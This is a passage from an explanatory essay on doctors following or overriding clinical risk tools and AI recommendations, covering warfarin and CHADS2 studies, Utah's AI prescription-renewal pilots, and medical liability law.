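Warfarin is also the main drug in a detailed study of why doctors depart from a risk category. In atrial fibrillation, clots can form in the heart and cause a stroke. Anticoagulants such as warfarin prevent many of these strokes but can cause life-threatening bleeding. The CHADS2 score estimates the stroke risk by giving one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over, and two for a previous stroke. American guidelines of 2006 and 2008 recommended an anticoagulant for scores of two or more.

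Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2022), in *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines*, studied 113,270 newly diagnosed patients of the US Veterans Health Administration between 2002 and 2013, and the nearly 5,800 physicians who treated them. They took the first mention of the score in each physician's notes as the date the physician began using it. After that date, physicians prescribed less often to low-scoring patients, by about five percentage points, and slightly more often to high-scoring ones. They still departed from the guideline in more than 40% of cases.

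To judge those departures, the researchers applied machine learning to individual patients' data from eight randomised trials and estimated how much an anticoagulant lowers stroke risk for different kinds of patient. They checked the method by predicting each trial's results from the other seven. For the veterans, they estimated that the drug would prevent about three strokes a year per 100 patients near the bottom of the range and six near the top.

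The doctors' choices prevented about as many strokes as picking the same number of patients at random would have. They treated 49.8% of patients and prevented 49.4% of the strokes that treating everyone would have prevented. Giving the same number of prescriptions to the patients with the highest CHADS2 scores would have prevented 14% more strokes. Following the full machine-learning estimates would have prevented 22% more, or about 45 strokes a year per 10,000 patients.

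The researchers also looked for signs that the doctors knew something not captured in the estimates. In the trials, the kinds of patients whom doctors preferred to treat had not benefited more than the estimates predicted. Frailty, falls, earlier bleeding and many other recorded facts explained little about who got the drug. Some of the doctors' reasons may have been bad. Abaluck and colleagues cite a survey in which physicians overestimated the rate of brain haemorrhage on warfarin more than tenfold, and a study in which one patient's recent bleed affected what doctors prescribed to others.

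All this assumed that the drug causes the same amount of extra bleeding in everyone, because the trials had shown no reliable differences. Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2025) dropped that assumption in *Are Guidelines Worth Following?*, and much of the earlier conclusion no longer held. The veterans had a higher underlying risk of bleeding than the trial participants (5.0% against 2.7%), and those whom the drug would protect most from stroke also tended to be the most likely to bleed. If the drug adds bleeding in proportion to that underlying risk, strict adherence to CHADS2 can do worse than prescribing at random, and over 90% of physicians outperform the score. But if the added bleeding is unrelated to the benefit, no physician does. The trials were too small to show which is true.

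CHADS2 therefore leaves out the drug's harms, which the doctors seem to have been weighing, though inconsistently. Chan, in an abstract also titled *Are Guidelines Worth Following?*, reports that ranking patients by how physicians as a group would treat them does better than strict adherence to the known guidelines. Pooling the doctors' decisions keeps their shared knowledge and removes their individual habits. The team also designed a guideline to limit the damage under the worst-case assumption, and estimates that it may do considerably better than current prescribing. The 2025 results thus weaken the case for following CHADS2 more than the case for following a rule that accounts for the drug's harms.

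### AI recommendations and doctors' decisions compared

Newer tools recommend a treatment outright. At Cedars-Sinai Connect, a virtual urgent care clinic in Los Angeles, software from the company K Health questions the patient by chat, draws on the medical record and suggests diagnoses, prescriptions and tests before the video visit. Tel Aviv University's *Can AI Help Doctors Make Better Diagnoses?* reports that Dan Zeltzer and colleagues compared these suggestions with the physicians' final decisions in 461 visits in the summer of 2024. Four doctors with at least ten years' experience graded both, using the patient's history and a transcript of the visit. They rated 77% of the AI recommendations as optimal and 2.8% as potentially harmful, compared with 67% and 4.6% of the physicians' decisions.

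The AI and the physician received the same grade in 68% of visits. The AI did better in 21%, for example by not recommending antibiotics for a virus or by noticing earlier infections in the patient's record. The physician did better in 11%, and some of these cases resemble Meehl's broken leg. For example, if a COVID-19 patient reports shortness of breath, the software might send them to the emergency room, while a doctor on the video call may recognise mild congestion.

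The study is weaker evidence about overrides than these percentages suggest. According to Cedars-Sinai's *Artificial Intelligence Has Potential to Aid Physician Decisions During Virtual Urgent Care* (2025), physicians had to scroll down to see the AI's treatment suggestions, and the researchers do not know how many did, so some apparent overrides may come from physicians who never saw the suggestion. The comparison also leaves out the roughly one in five cases in which the software makes no recommendation because its confidence is low. K Health, which set up the clinic in a joint venture with Cedars-Sinai, funded the work.

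In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Google researchers Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) used a written standard instead of a panel like the one Zeltzer's team had used. They divided 200 written cases among nine primary care physicians. For each case, the physician wrote a plan, saw a recommendation from Google's Gemini model, and could then revise the plan. Another Gemini model graded both versions against *BMJ Best Practice*, a reference work for clinicians. When the researchers tested this grader on AI-written plans, it gave the same grade as physicians in 89% of cases. The share of physicians' plans that followed the reference rose from 50.5% to 70.0% after revision, and only 3% of plans got a worse grade.

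This measure favours a tool that lists everything the reference work mentions over a doctor who writes short notes and spreads tests over several visits. More than half of the cases were also outside ordinary primary care. Better plans do not necessarily make patients healthier, either. Bergamaschi and colleagues cite a primary care trial in which an AI system improved treatment plans but did not significantly reduce treatment failures within 14 days.

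Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested a model that recommends fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis. Using the records of 6,928 patients, they estimated that following the model would have led to better outcomes overall than the original doctors' choices. But the advantage disappeared in some kinds of complex cases, such as patients with abnormal results in at least five organ systems.

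They then gave 228 critical care physicians up to six complex cases each. Five experts had already rated every possible treatment without seeing the model's output. Physicians working unaided chose a top-rated treatment in 47.1% of decisions. Those who saw the model's single recommended treatment did so in 56.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. If they had always followed the recommendation, they would have chosen a top-rated treatment in 31.8% of decisions.

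When the recommendation was poor, many of these physicians chose a plan close to it, for example by accepting its advice on fluids but not on blood-pressure drugs. These plans were optimal far more often than plans further from the recommendation. Some physicians said the advice had made them think harder about the patient. But the recommendation also made physicians more likely to choose the exact treatment it named, and this effect was not measurably weaker when the advice was poor. Following the tool by default looks safer for common complaints with settled guidelines than for patients with several conflicting problems.

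### Turning the view into a rule

A doctor applying this view would follow the category unless they could name something about the patient that the tool got wrong or left out, say whether it changes the risk, the benefit or the harm, and give reasons to think the change is large enough to alter the decision. It helps to ask whether they would make the same exception for every patient with that feature.

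A 78-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation, high blood pressure and diabetes has a CHADS2 score of 3, so the guideline recommends an anticoagulant. Her doctor might have any of these reasons for withholding it.

| Reason for withholding the drug | Does it justify a departure? |
|---|---|
| She had a bleeding stomach ulcer last month | Yes. The score ignores bleeding, and a recent bleed makes the drug more dangerous |
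| She understands the risks and would rather not take it | Yes. The score does not include her preferences |
| The diabetes entry is a mistake | Not by itself. The doctor should correct the entry, but her score is then 2, and the advice stays the same |
| She seems frail | Not yet. The doctor should say what harm frailty makes more likely, and roughly by how much |
| Another patient bled on warfarin last week | No. That reveals nothing about her |

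How firmly the doctor should hold to the default depends on who has tested the tool and on which patients. Ideally, someone other than the developer has tested it on patients like the doctor's own and reported both its calibration and how well it ranks patients. Cai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Application of a warfarin dosing calculator to guide individualized dosing*, tried out a calculator in China that relied on data from European and American patients. Nobody had yet verified its accuracy in Chinese patients. Language models have a similar weakness. When Bergamaschi and colleagues wrote paired cases on which US and international guidance differ, Gemini models scored 11 percentage points lower on the international versions. The models also often gave outdated advice when guidance had recently changed.

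A doctor should not follow the category by default if nobody has tested the tool on similar patients, or if the tool, its cut-offs or the treatment guideline has changed since the test. The same applies if the category leaves out something the decision depends on, as CHADS2 leaves out bleeding. The sepsis results support two more exceptions, for patients whose plausible treatments differ widely and for patients with abnormal results in many organ systems. Severe illness alone did not make the sepsis model perform significantly worse, so it is not a sufficient reason to override the category. When software such as K Health's gives no recommendation because its confidence is low, the doctor has no default to follow.

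### Objections and replies

One objection is that a tool may be badly calibrated where the doctor works. The older cardiovascular equations overestimated risk, so doctors who followed them would have given statins to many people whose true risk was below the threshold. Supporters reply that someone should then recalibrate the tool for everyone, because an individual doctor can hardly detect the problem. If a tool predicts ten events among a doctor's 100 patients, six or fewer would occur about 12% of the time even if the tool were perfectly calibrated. The reply is convincing where a hospital checks and corrects its tools. A small practice may have nobody to do that, and a doctor there who knows of published evidence that the tool overestimates risk has a specific reason to discount its categories for all similar patients.

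Doctors also know things that nobody has recorded. The rule allows them to override the category when such a fact is decisive, and supporters doubt only that doctors can tell decisive facts from weak ones. Overrides can also bring in influences unrelated to the patient. In *Overcoming Medical Overuse with AI Assistance*, Wang, Wei and Xue (2024) had 120 medical students choose medicines for exam cases and attributed 57% of the overtreatment to how the experiment paid the students.

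However, studies in Meehl's tradition mostly compared predictions of a single outcome, while a prescriber has to weigh several. The relevant facts a tool leaves out may therefore be common, as bleeding risk was among the veterans. In the Danish antibiotic study, the general practitioners' extra information was also useful for patients in the middle of the risk range. Doctors will more often have a good reason to depart from a tool that leaves out more of this information.

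The most troubling objection is that the outcome data a tool learns from can be misleading. Abaluck and colleagues found two such problems in the veterans' records. In an audit at one hospital, 40% of the patients coded as having a current stroke had only had one in the past. And even after adjustment for many recorded characteristics, patients on anticoagulants appeared to have slightly more strokes than untreated patients, probably because doctors gave the drug to people at higher risk. A tool trained on those records alone could learn that the drug does not work. The sepsis model could be distorted in the same way, because it scored each treatment by the death rate among similar patients who had received it, and doctors may have reserved some treatments for the sickest.

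Supporters can reply that doctors learn from the same distorted experience, and with far fewer patients. Charles Manski, in *Improving Clinical Guidelines and Decisions under Uncertainty*, criticises both clinical judgement and questionable methods in the research behind guidelines. But a tool's error can affect more patients than one doctor's mistaken belief, because the tool can repeat it in every hospital that uses it. Developers can avoid much of the distortion by using outcomes that do not depend on the treating doctor's choices, such as a laboratory culture of every sample, or by estimating the benefit of treatment from randomised trials, as Abaluck and colleagues did. Trial results may still not apply to a doctor's patients if the trials recruited healthier people, as the anticoagulant trials appear to have done.

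## The case for letting software decide some cases without a physician

A doctor who follows the category by default still looks at each case and signs each prescription. Some researchers, companies and state officials would let software decide some cases alone. They argue that having a doctor and software review cases together improves accuracy less than people expect, and takes up doctors' time while other patients wait weeks to see them.

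### Separate roles instead of joint review

Pranav Rajpurkar, an AI researcher at Harvard, and the cardiologist Eric Topol made the argument for radiology in a 2025 editorial, *Beyond Assistance*. According to RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, they think radiologists who see an AI's suggestions ignore some good ones and accept some bad ones because they can't tell when to trust the software and when to trust themselves. They propose three ways of dividing the work between radiologists and AI, and don't favour complete automation.

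In an AI-first workflow, software does the groundwork, such as pulling the relevant history from the patient's record, and the radiologist then interprets the scan. In a doctor-first workflow, the radiologist reads the scan, and software writes the report and suggests follow-up. Case allocation is the only one of the three in which software handles some cases without a doctor. Radiologists handle others, and the two share the rest. If case allocation were applied to prescriptions, software might renew statins for patients whose condition is stable and pass everyone else to a doctor.

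It may seem odd that one party could do better alone than two together. A hypothetical example shows how. Suppose a tool sorts 1,000 patients into 800 clear cases and 200 unclear ones, and the different arrangements get these shares right:

| Who decides | Clear cases | Unclear cases | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone | 97% | 65% | 906 |
| Doctor alone | 92% | 80% | 896 |
| Doctor who sees the tool's output | 94% | 76% | 904 |
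| Tool for clear cases, doctor for unclear ones | 97% | 80% | 936 |

A doctor who sees the tool's output overrides it too often in clear cases and follows it too often in unclear ones. Letting the software decide the clear cases and the doctor decide the rest avoids both mistakes, and 800 patients no longer need a doctor's time. A doctor who weighed the output perfectly would get at least 936 cases right, since they could copy this division and might improve on it. The argument therefore depends on doctors combining evidence badly. Agarwal and colleagues found some support for this in an experiment where seeing an AI's predictions did not make radiologists more accurate on average.

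The example also assumes that the tool can separate hard cases from clear ones. If it gives a wrong answer with high confidence because it lacks some fact about the patient, the case counts as clear and no doctor sees it. The example assumes, too, that doctors stay as good at unclear cases after they stop seeing easy ones. Ribers and Ullrich's antibiotic simulations relied on a similar assumption.

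### A risk score that sets the number of readers

The largest test of allocation by risk score comes from breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial that compared this routine with a software-supported one in about 106,000 women. The software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

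Screening with the software found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings, were 12% less common, but the difference was not statistically significant. The news site ecancer reported in January 2026 that interim results had shown a 44% cut in reading workload. Each scan ordinarily gets two readings, so a 44% cut leaves about 1.12 per scan, meaning roughly one scan in eight went to a second reader.

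The interval cancers matter more than the higher detection rate, because screening can raise that rate by finding tumours that would never have caused trouble, which helps no one. An interval cancer is one that screening missed or that grew quickly afterwards. The trial's interval cancer results are good evidence that the software-supported routine is not much worse, but only weak evidence that it is better.

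In the Swedish trial, a radiologist still read every scan and could notice a tumour that the software had scored as low risk. The trial supports using a score to decide which scans need a second reader, which is a smaller step than removing the only reader. Radiologists also saw the software's score and its marks on suspicious areas, so some of the gain may have come from this assistance, which Rajpurkar and Topol criticise. Their own example of case allocation, in which software clears normal results and passes on only the abnormal ones, goes well beyond what the trial tested.

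### How Utah let software renew prescriptions

Utah has gone further by letting a chatbot renew prescriptions. American state and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed professionals, but in 2024 Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy that can suspend state rules for supervised trials. Its first medical trial was with Doctronic, a New York company whose chatbot authorises further supplies of drugs that a clinician has already prescribed. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Despite its title, the parties signed it in October 2025. Renewals began that December, according to The Salt Lake Tribune (2026).

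The agreement lets the software authorise a pharmacist to renew a Utah resident's prescription. The state's licensing division promises that for twelve months it will not enforce its rules on unlicensed practice against Doctronic for these renewals. The waiver also releases the company from a telehealth provider's duty to keep a medical record and give the patient access to it, but patients keep their right to sue.

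Each renewal carries a licensed physician's name. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* presents this as a guarantee that an accountable practitioner stands behind every order, and adds that the licensing standards for these professionals are unchanged. But in the agreement, the division promises not to discipline a Doctronic physician merely for being the named prescriber on renewals the AI handled, provided the physician had no direct contact with the patient. The named physician therefore faces little of the threat to their licence that is supposed to make them accountable.

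Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes software that renews prescriptions. The patient pays $4, proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or its label. The software checks the prescription against a national database of dispensed medicines. It then asks what she takes the drug for, whether it works, what else she takes, and whether she has had side effects, new illnesses or allergies. If her answers fit the guidelines, it renews the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days. It is not allowed to change the dose or start a new drug.

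The list of about 190 drugs includes statins, blood pressure tablets, antidepressants, contraceptives and the anticoagulants apixaban and rivaroxaban. It excludes controlled substances, injections and short courses of antibiotics. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) states that the list also excludes drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring. This is doubtful, because the list includes levothyroxine, for an underactive thyroid, and sacubitril-valsartan, for heart failure, and Nonalgorithmic points out that patients need blood tests to use either safely.

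Doctors' checks become lighter in stages. At first, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. Physicians review each of the next 1,000 afterwards, then check a monthly sample of 5 to 10%. The Office must approve each move to the next stage. The agreement originally ended the first stage after 250 patients in total, but the state later changed this to 250 prescriptions within each group of medicines. Under the original rule, 250 uneventful renewals of blood pressure tablets could have ended advance review for anticoagulants that doctors had hardly checked.

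Even a sample of 250 renewals is small for detecting rare dangers. If physicians found no dangerous renewal among the 250, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, or one in 83, at the usual 95% confidence level. If they found none in a further 1,000, that upper limit would fall to about one in 400.

The software must pass a case to a physician if the case falls outside the guidelines, if the patient's answers suggest a complication from the drug, or if it finds conflicting information, such as a more recent prescription at a different dose. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can send it to one of Doctronic's doctors.

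"Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," Jaiswal and colleagues wrote in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in August 2026, as Nonalgorithmic reports. They found nothing in the public documents to show that the software has access to laboratory results or physicians' notes. If a patient doesn't know that her kidneys have started to fail, she will truthfully report that nothing has changed, and the software will treat hers as a clear case.

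### The first nine months

The AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests patients made from January to September 2026. The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained these figures, which Doctronic had reported to the state, and the radio station KUER published them in October. Zach Boyd, who heads the AI office, told the Associated Press that the software had been too cautious and often sent uncontroversial decisions to doctors (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). This caution protects patients but limits how much work the software can save doctors.

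The low number also means that the pilot has produced little evidence about software acting alone. When Perrone wrote in July, doctors were still reviewing every order before it went out. If only completed renewals count towards the 250, a total of fewer than 600 means that at most two groups of medicines could have left the first stage by the end of September.

Doctronic reports 97% agreement with human doctors and no adverse events. The state was still checking these figures in the autumn, with the help of ten volunteer clinicians. In 13 of the renewals under review, both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI and there was a safety concern. That would be about 2% if the physicians reviewed 600 renewals, and more if they reviewed fewer.

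A system with a 97% agreement rate could still be useless. Suppose 97 of every 100 requests are appropriate. Software that approved everything would agree with careful doctors 97% of the time but catch none of the three patients who should have stopped or changed their drug. According to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This is encouraging, but it has the same weakness, since doctors also agree with each other on easy cases. The share of unsuitable renewals that the software stopped would be a more useful figure, but measuring it would require either far more cases or a test set that deliberately includes known dangers.

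An earlier update, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, covered roughly the first three months. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and no disagreement between the software and its supervising clinicians was rated above "minor-to-moderate" risk. Outside testers had found weaknesses under deliberate misuse. The Office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had left most measurements of them for later stages.

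### The medical board's objections

In an April letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the programme immediately. The signers complained that they had heard of the agreement only once the system was live. They also rejected the idea that renewals are routine. They argued that each one requires a fresh look at the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that patients who go without this may stay on outdated treatment for years. The board's chair, Alan Smith, later gave Perrone the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer.

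The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that medical professionals had vetted the plan, that the Office could cancel it at any time, and that a physician was reviewing every renewal. The physician review answers the board only during the first stage, and the pilot is meant to find out whether the state can safely end that stage.

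The Office made a stronger case in its May memorandum by comparing the software with how renewals usually happen. In many practices, a covering clinician works through a queue of requests with little individual review. Utah pharmacists may already dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval. By one estimate, 22% of adults in the state have no primary care provider, so some patients who can't use the software may run out of their tablets. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Perrone that the company wants to provide care where patients need it.

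This comparison is fair, but the Office conceded that it is incomplete. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may remember her. Past test results are also most informative in long-term illness, which is what the pilot covers. The Office nevertheless recommended only that Doctronic encourage patients to share their health records or accept a free video visit, because a strict requirement would exclude many of the people the service is supposed to help.

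Whether that is the right choice depends on numbers nobody has yet. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 patients due for renewal have developed a reason to stop the drug, and that ordinary review would catch 15 of them while the software, without test results, would catch 11. If the software approves those four extra unsuitable renewals but prevents 40 people from running out, it does more good than harm unless an unsuitable renewal is over ten times as harmful as an interruption. For an antihistamine, it is easy to accept that the difference is smaller than that. With an anticoagulant, both mistakes can be fatal, because an unsuitable renewal may lead to a major bleed and an interruption may lead to a stroke.

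The board did win some changes. The state removed flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and the painkiller ingredient butalbital from the list, and the board set up a working group that reviews new proposals. For apixaban, rivaroxaban and the antiplatelet drug clopidogrel, the Office proposed that the software ask about signs of bleeding, interacting drugs and planned procedures before every renewal, and refer the patient to a physician if any answer is yes. The first supply would last 30 days. A physician would see the patient at about 90 days and review the treatment twice a year after that, with current laboratory values on file. Under these rules, a physician would still decide whether an anticoagulant remained appropriate, and the software would only handle renewals between those reviews.

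### Psychiatric drugs and first prescriptions

Utah has since approved other pilots, two of which are especially useful to compare with Doctronic's.

| Company | What the software may do | Physicians' check before sending | Agreement needed to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renew about 190 drugs | First 250 prescriptions in each drug group | Agreed benchmarks, plus the Office's approval |
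| Legion Health | Renew psychiatric maintenance drugs | First 250 requests | More than 98% |
| Nolla Health | Diagnose mild acne and start treatment with creams and gels | Two physicians review every prescription in the first stage | At least 95%, and no missed safety exclusion |

Legion may renew drugs such as SSRIs, a common class of antidepressants, but not benzodiazepines, antipsychotics or any controlled substance. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Legion's software must hand the case to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy. The state again cites access to care, since up to 500,000 residents lack adequate mental health care and a patient whose antidepressant runs out may get worse.

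Psychiatric renewals are hard for a system that relies on what patients report. Doctronic's list also includes SSRIs, and the Office's memorandum on Doctronic gives a recent diagnosis of bipolar disorder as an example of something a patient might not mention. Such a diagnosis matters for anyone taking an SSRI. Legion's agreement thresholds are strict, allowing at most four disagreements in the first 250 requests and nine in the next 1,000, but a disagreement over a missed suicidal patient counts the same as one over the length of a supply.

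In October 2026, Utah added three more pilots. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) lists them as acne treatment, prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy. Vaidya's *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (2026) reports that they could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review. Only the acne pilot, run by Nolla, involves starting patients on a drug. Its software may prescribe topical treatments such as tretinoin and azelaic acid, but not acne tablets. It must turn away or refer minors, people who are pregnant or breastfeeding, and anyone with severe acne.

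### Renewing a drug and starting one

When software renews a statin, someone else has already decided that the patient's risk justified the drug and that she was willing to take it, and she has shown that she can tolerate it. The software only has to check whether anything important has changed. Starting a statin requires estimating her risk and how much the drug would lower it, then discussing with her whether the benefit is worth it to her. Doing one of these tasks well is weak evidence of being able to do the other.

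The main evidence on renewals by this kind of software comes from the Utah pilots' results so far, nearly all of them from cases that a physician also reviewed. Doctronic's application relied partly on a study by its own staff of 500 urgent-care visits, in which the software's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases and the treatment plans aligned in 99.2%. But those patients came with new complaints, so the study provides little evidence on whether the software can recognize that a man who has taken the same tablet for six years should now stop.

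That study is more relevant to starting drugs, as are the Danish simulations and the comparison at Cedars-Sinai Connect. Physicians made the actual decisions in all of these, so none shows what happens to patients when software starts treatment alone. Nolla's pilot may begin to show this, but only for treatments that can do little harm, such as acne creams, and success with those would not show whether software should start a blood thinner.

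Poller's warfarin trial is better evidence than any of these, because it randomised patients and counted bleeds and clots. It concerned dose changes, which Utah's renewal pilots forbid. Changing a warfarin dose isn't necessarily riskier than renewing a prescription, because the next blood test soon reveals a mistake, and most of the renewals in Utah have no such check.

### Proposals to license software as a prescriber

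Utah's waivers last up to 12 months at first, and the Office can then grant up to two 12-month extensions. Some lawmakers would rather give software permanent legal status. H.R. 238, a bill by the Arizona congressman David Schweikert, would let AI qualify as a practitioner able to prescribe drugs if the state authorises it and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025) notes that the bill doesn't specify which drugs or settings it covers, or whether a physician must review the prescriptions.

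The House of Representatives referred the bill to its Committee on Energy and Commerce in January 2025. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027. Schweikert's 2023 version never left committee. Even if the new bill became law, software would need approval from both the FDA and a state. The FDA told Perrone in July that it had not authorised any AI chatbots.

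State lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services, many based on a template from the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours AI. Its director of health policy, Adam Meier, attributes the resistance mainly to health workers' economic fears, but the companies that would sell these services also have an economic interest.

Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, criticised Utah's approach in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026) but doesn't oppose AI prescribing. He told Perrone that Utah had in effect already given a medical licence to something that isn't human, and that it should have demanded data on renewals before the launch. He thinks software should have to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors, who train and sit examinations for years before they can practise. Utah is considering a similar idea.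 One possible long-term model in its slides for the medical board combines training that the FDA evaluates, a "digital residency" under state monitoring, and continuing enforcement by the licensing division. Rajpurkar and Topol also want a clinical certification pathway, perhaps run by independent bodies, because they think no single agency could handle it.

A licence would suit software in some ways, because examiners could test it on thousands of cases, including rare dangers that few doctors meet during training. Unlike a doctor, though, a chatbot can change overnight if the company replaces the model behind it, so regulators would have to decide which updates require a new examination. The software could also prescribe for an unlimited number of patients, which would make any mistake the examination missed more serious.

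Taking away the licence would stop further harm but would not compensate anyone. Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May, the Office proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for claims over renewals. It now says companies in its pilots may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must either carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure themselves.

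## The case for holding hospitals and developers responsible

A company whose chatbot renews prescriptions on its own is an obvious target for a lawsuit, which may explain why Doctronic tried to cap its damages. If a doctor has reviewed the software's output, the doctor is usually easier to sue. Some researchers think this is unfair because the doctor may have had little control over the mistake, and the AMA has begun to lobby for a change in the law. They want the hospitals that choose these tools and the companies that build them to take on more of the responsibility.

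### Blame without control

A car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019) argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the blame despite having had limited control over the system, which protects the system's reputation. She based the idea on several well-known accidents and the press coverage of them.

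Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, make a similar argument about legal liability in medicine. A "liability sink" is a person who absorbs the legal consequences of a machine's errors. Their example is a tool that recommends insulin for a patient with diabetes. The doctor can accept the recommendation or replace it, but may not know that the tool is less accurate for some ethnic groups. The recommendation may also make the doctor doubt a sound judgement. NHS guidance in England nevertheless requires a health professional to make the final decision, and warns that this person may be legally accountable for it.

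Lawton and colleagues compare the doctor to the driver of a partly self-driving car. In many Tesla collisions, Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact, but the driver would probably still be liable in a country with fault-based liability. The comparison fits a nurse or doctor handling a stream of sepsis alerts better than it fits a doctor discussing a statin, who has time to check the inputs and ask about family history. But even that doctor can't tell from one patient that a tool is badly calibrated.

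In *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, Bettelheim (2026) cites Johns Hopkins researchers who noted in 2025 that people consistently saw physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. The researchers attributed this to people's belief that the physician controls how the technology is used.

In England, patients also have practical reasons to sue the doctor rather than the developer. A claim against the developer would normally rely on product liability, which makes producers pay for harm caused by defective products. The patient would have to find the defect in an opaque model and prove that it caused the injury, which requires expensive experts. Lawton and colleagues add that the Consumer Protection Act 1987 appears not to cover software supplied without hardware. Where the Act does apply, courts assess the product as it was when supplied, so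 a later update that made the tool worse might not count as a defect.

A negligence claim against the doctor needs less evidence. The hospital usually pays the damages through vicarious liability, which makes employers liable for wrongs that employees commit in their work, but a court must first find that the doctor was at fault. For an employed doctor, then, the burden is mostly the finding of fault and the distress of the case. Lawton and colleagues point out that clinicians involved in such incidents can develop depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress disorder. (Tom Lawton, who runs clinical AI at a hospital trust in Bradford, listed himself as "a potential liability sink" in the paper's declaration of interests.)

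### Four possible outcomes in negligence law

To win a negligence case, a patient generally has to prove that the doctor owed her a duty of care, failed to meet it and so caused her injury. American courts have traditionally judged the doctor against standard care, meaning what other physicians normally do. Some courts now ask what a reasonable physician would have done.

Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, worked out what this means for a doctor who receives advice from a tool. If "right" means that the advice would have been best for the patient, there are four cases:

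| | The tool is right | The tool is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor follows it | No injury, so no claim | Injury. The doctor is probably safe if the treatment was standard care, and probably liable if it was not |
| The doctor rejects it | Injury. The doctor is probably safe if they gave standard care instead, and probably liable if they departed from it | No injury, so no claim |

On this analysis, a doctor who gives standard care avoids liability even when a better tool advised something else and the patient is harmed as a result. As MedTech Dive summarises the argument, doctors therefore have a reason to use AI only to confirm decisions they would have made anyway, and patients miss out on better care where the AI is right to differ. *Toward a human-centered digital ecosystem*, a 2026 paper on software that monitors hospital infections, repeats this concern.

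Price and colleagues expected the standard of care to change as tools became common, and for some risk categories it arguably has. A doctor who withholds a statin from a patient with a PREVENT risk of 12% departs from both the tool and the American guideline, and the patient's lawyer could cite either. Once a guideline has adopted a tool, doctors lose much of the legal protection that Price and colleagues saw in ignoring it.

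Proving causation is especially hard with preventive drugs. Suppose a tool wrongly labels a woman low risk, her doctor doesn't offer a statin, and she has a heart attack. If the statin would have cut her risk by 25%, three in four such heart attacks would have happened anyway. Civil courts generally ask whether the mistake more likely than not caused the injury, so she would probably lose, whether she sued the doctor, the hospital or the developer.

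### What courts have decided

As of late 2026, there seems to be no reported judgment or settlement on whether a doctor was negligent in following or overriding an AI recommendation. Experts told Bettelheim that few precedents have been established even in a field like radiology, where AI is widely used. Many malpractice claims settle before reaching a jury, so some disputes over AI recommendations may have ended without public notice.

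The closest case, *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*, concerned software that applied fixed rules. The Alabama Supreme Court ruled on it in 2023, and Justia reproduces the ruling. In 2015, Joshua Sampson, 29, went to a clinic for a heart check because his father had died with a congenital heart defect. The clinic sent his test measurements to HeartWise, whose software labeled each result normal or abnormal. It labeled his heart ultrasound normal. According to his mother, a nurse practitioner then told him, in effect, that he was healthy. He died 17 days later of an arrhythmia caused by an inherited heart condition.

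His widow sued HeartWise, the clinic and its two doctors. The court rejected her negligence claim against HeartWise partly because a licence agreement left final decisions about patients to the clinic, which is the reason press accounts often give. The court had other reasons too. She had accused HeartWise of misreading scans and failing to diagnose her husband, but reading scans and making diagnoses were the doctors' responsibilities. She had not alleged in her complaint that the software's rules were wrong or badly designed, and her experts did not say so. Her own cardiologist testified that the programme was meant for people in their fifties and blamed the clinic for using it on a man of 29.

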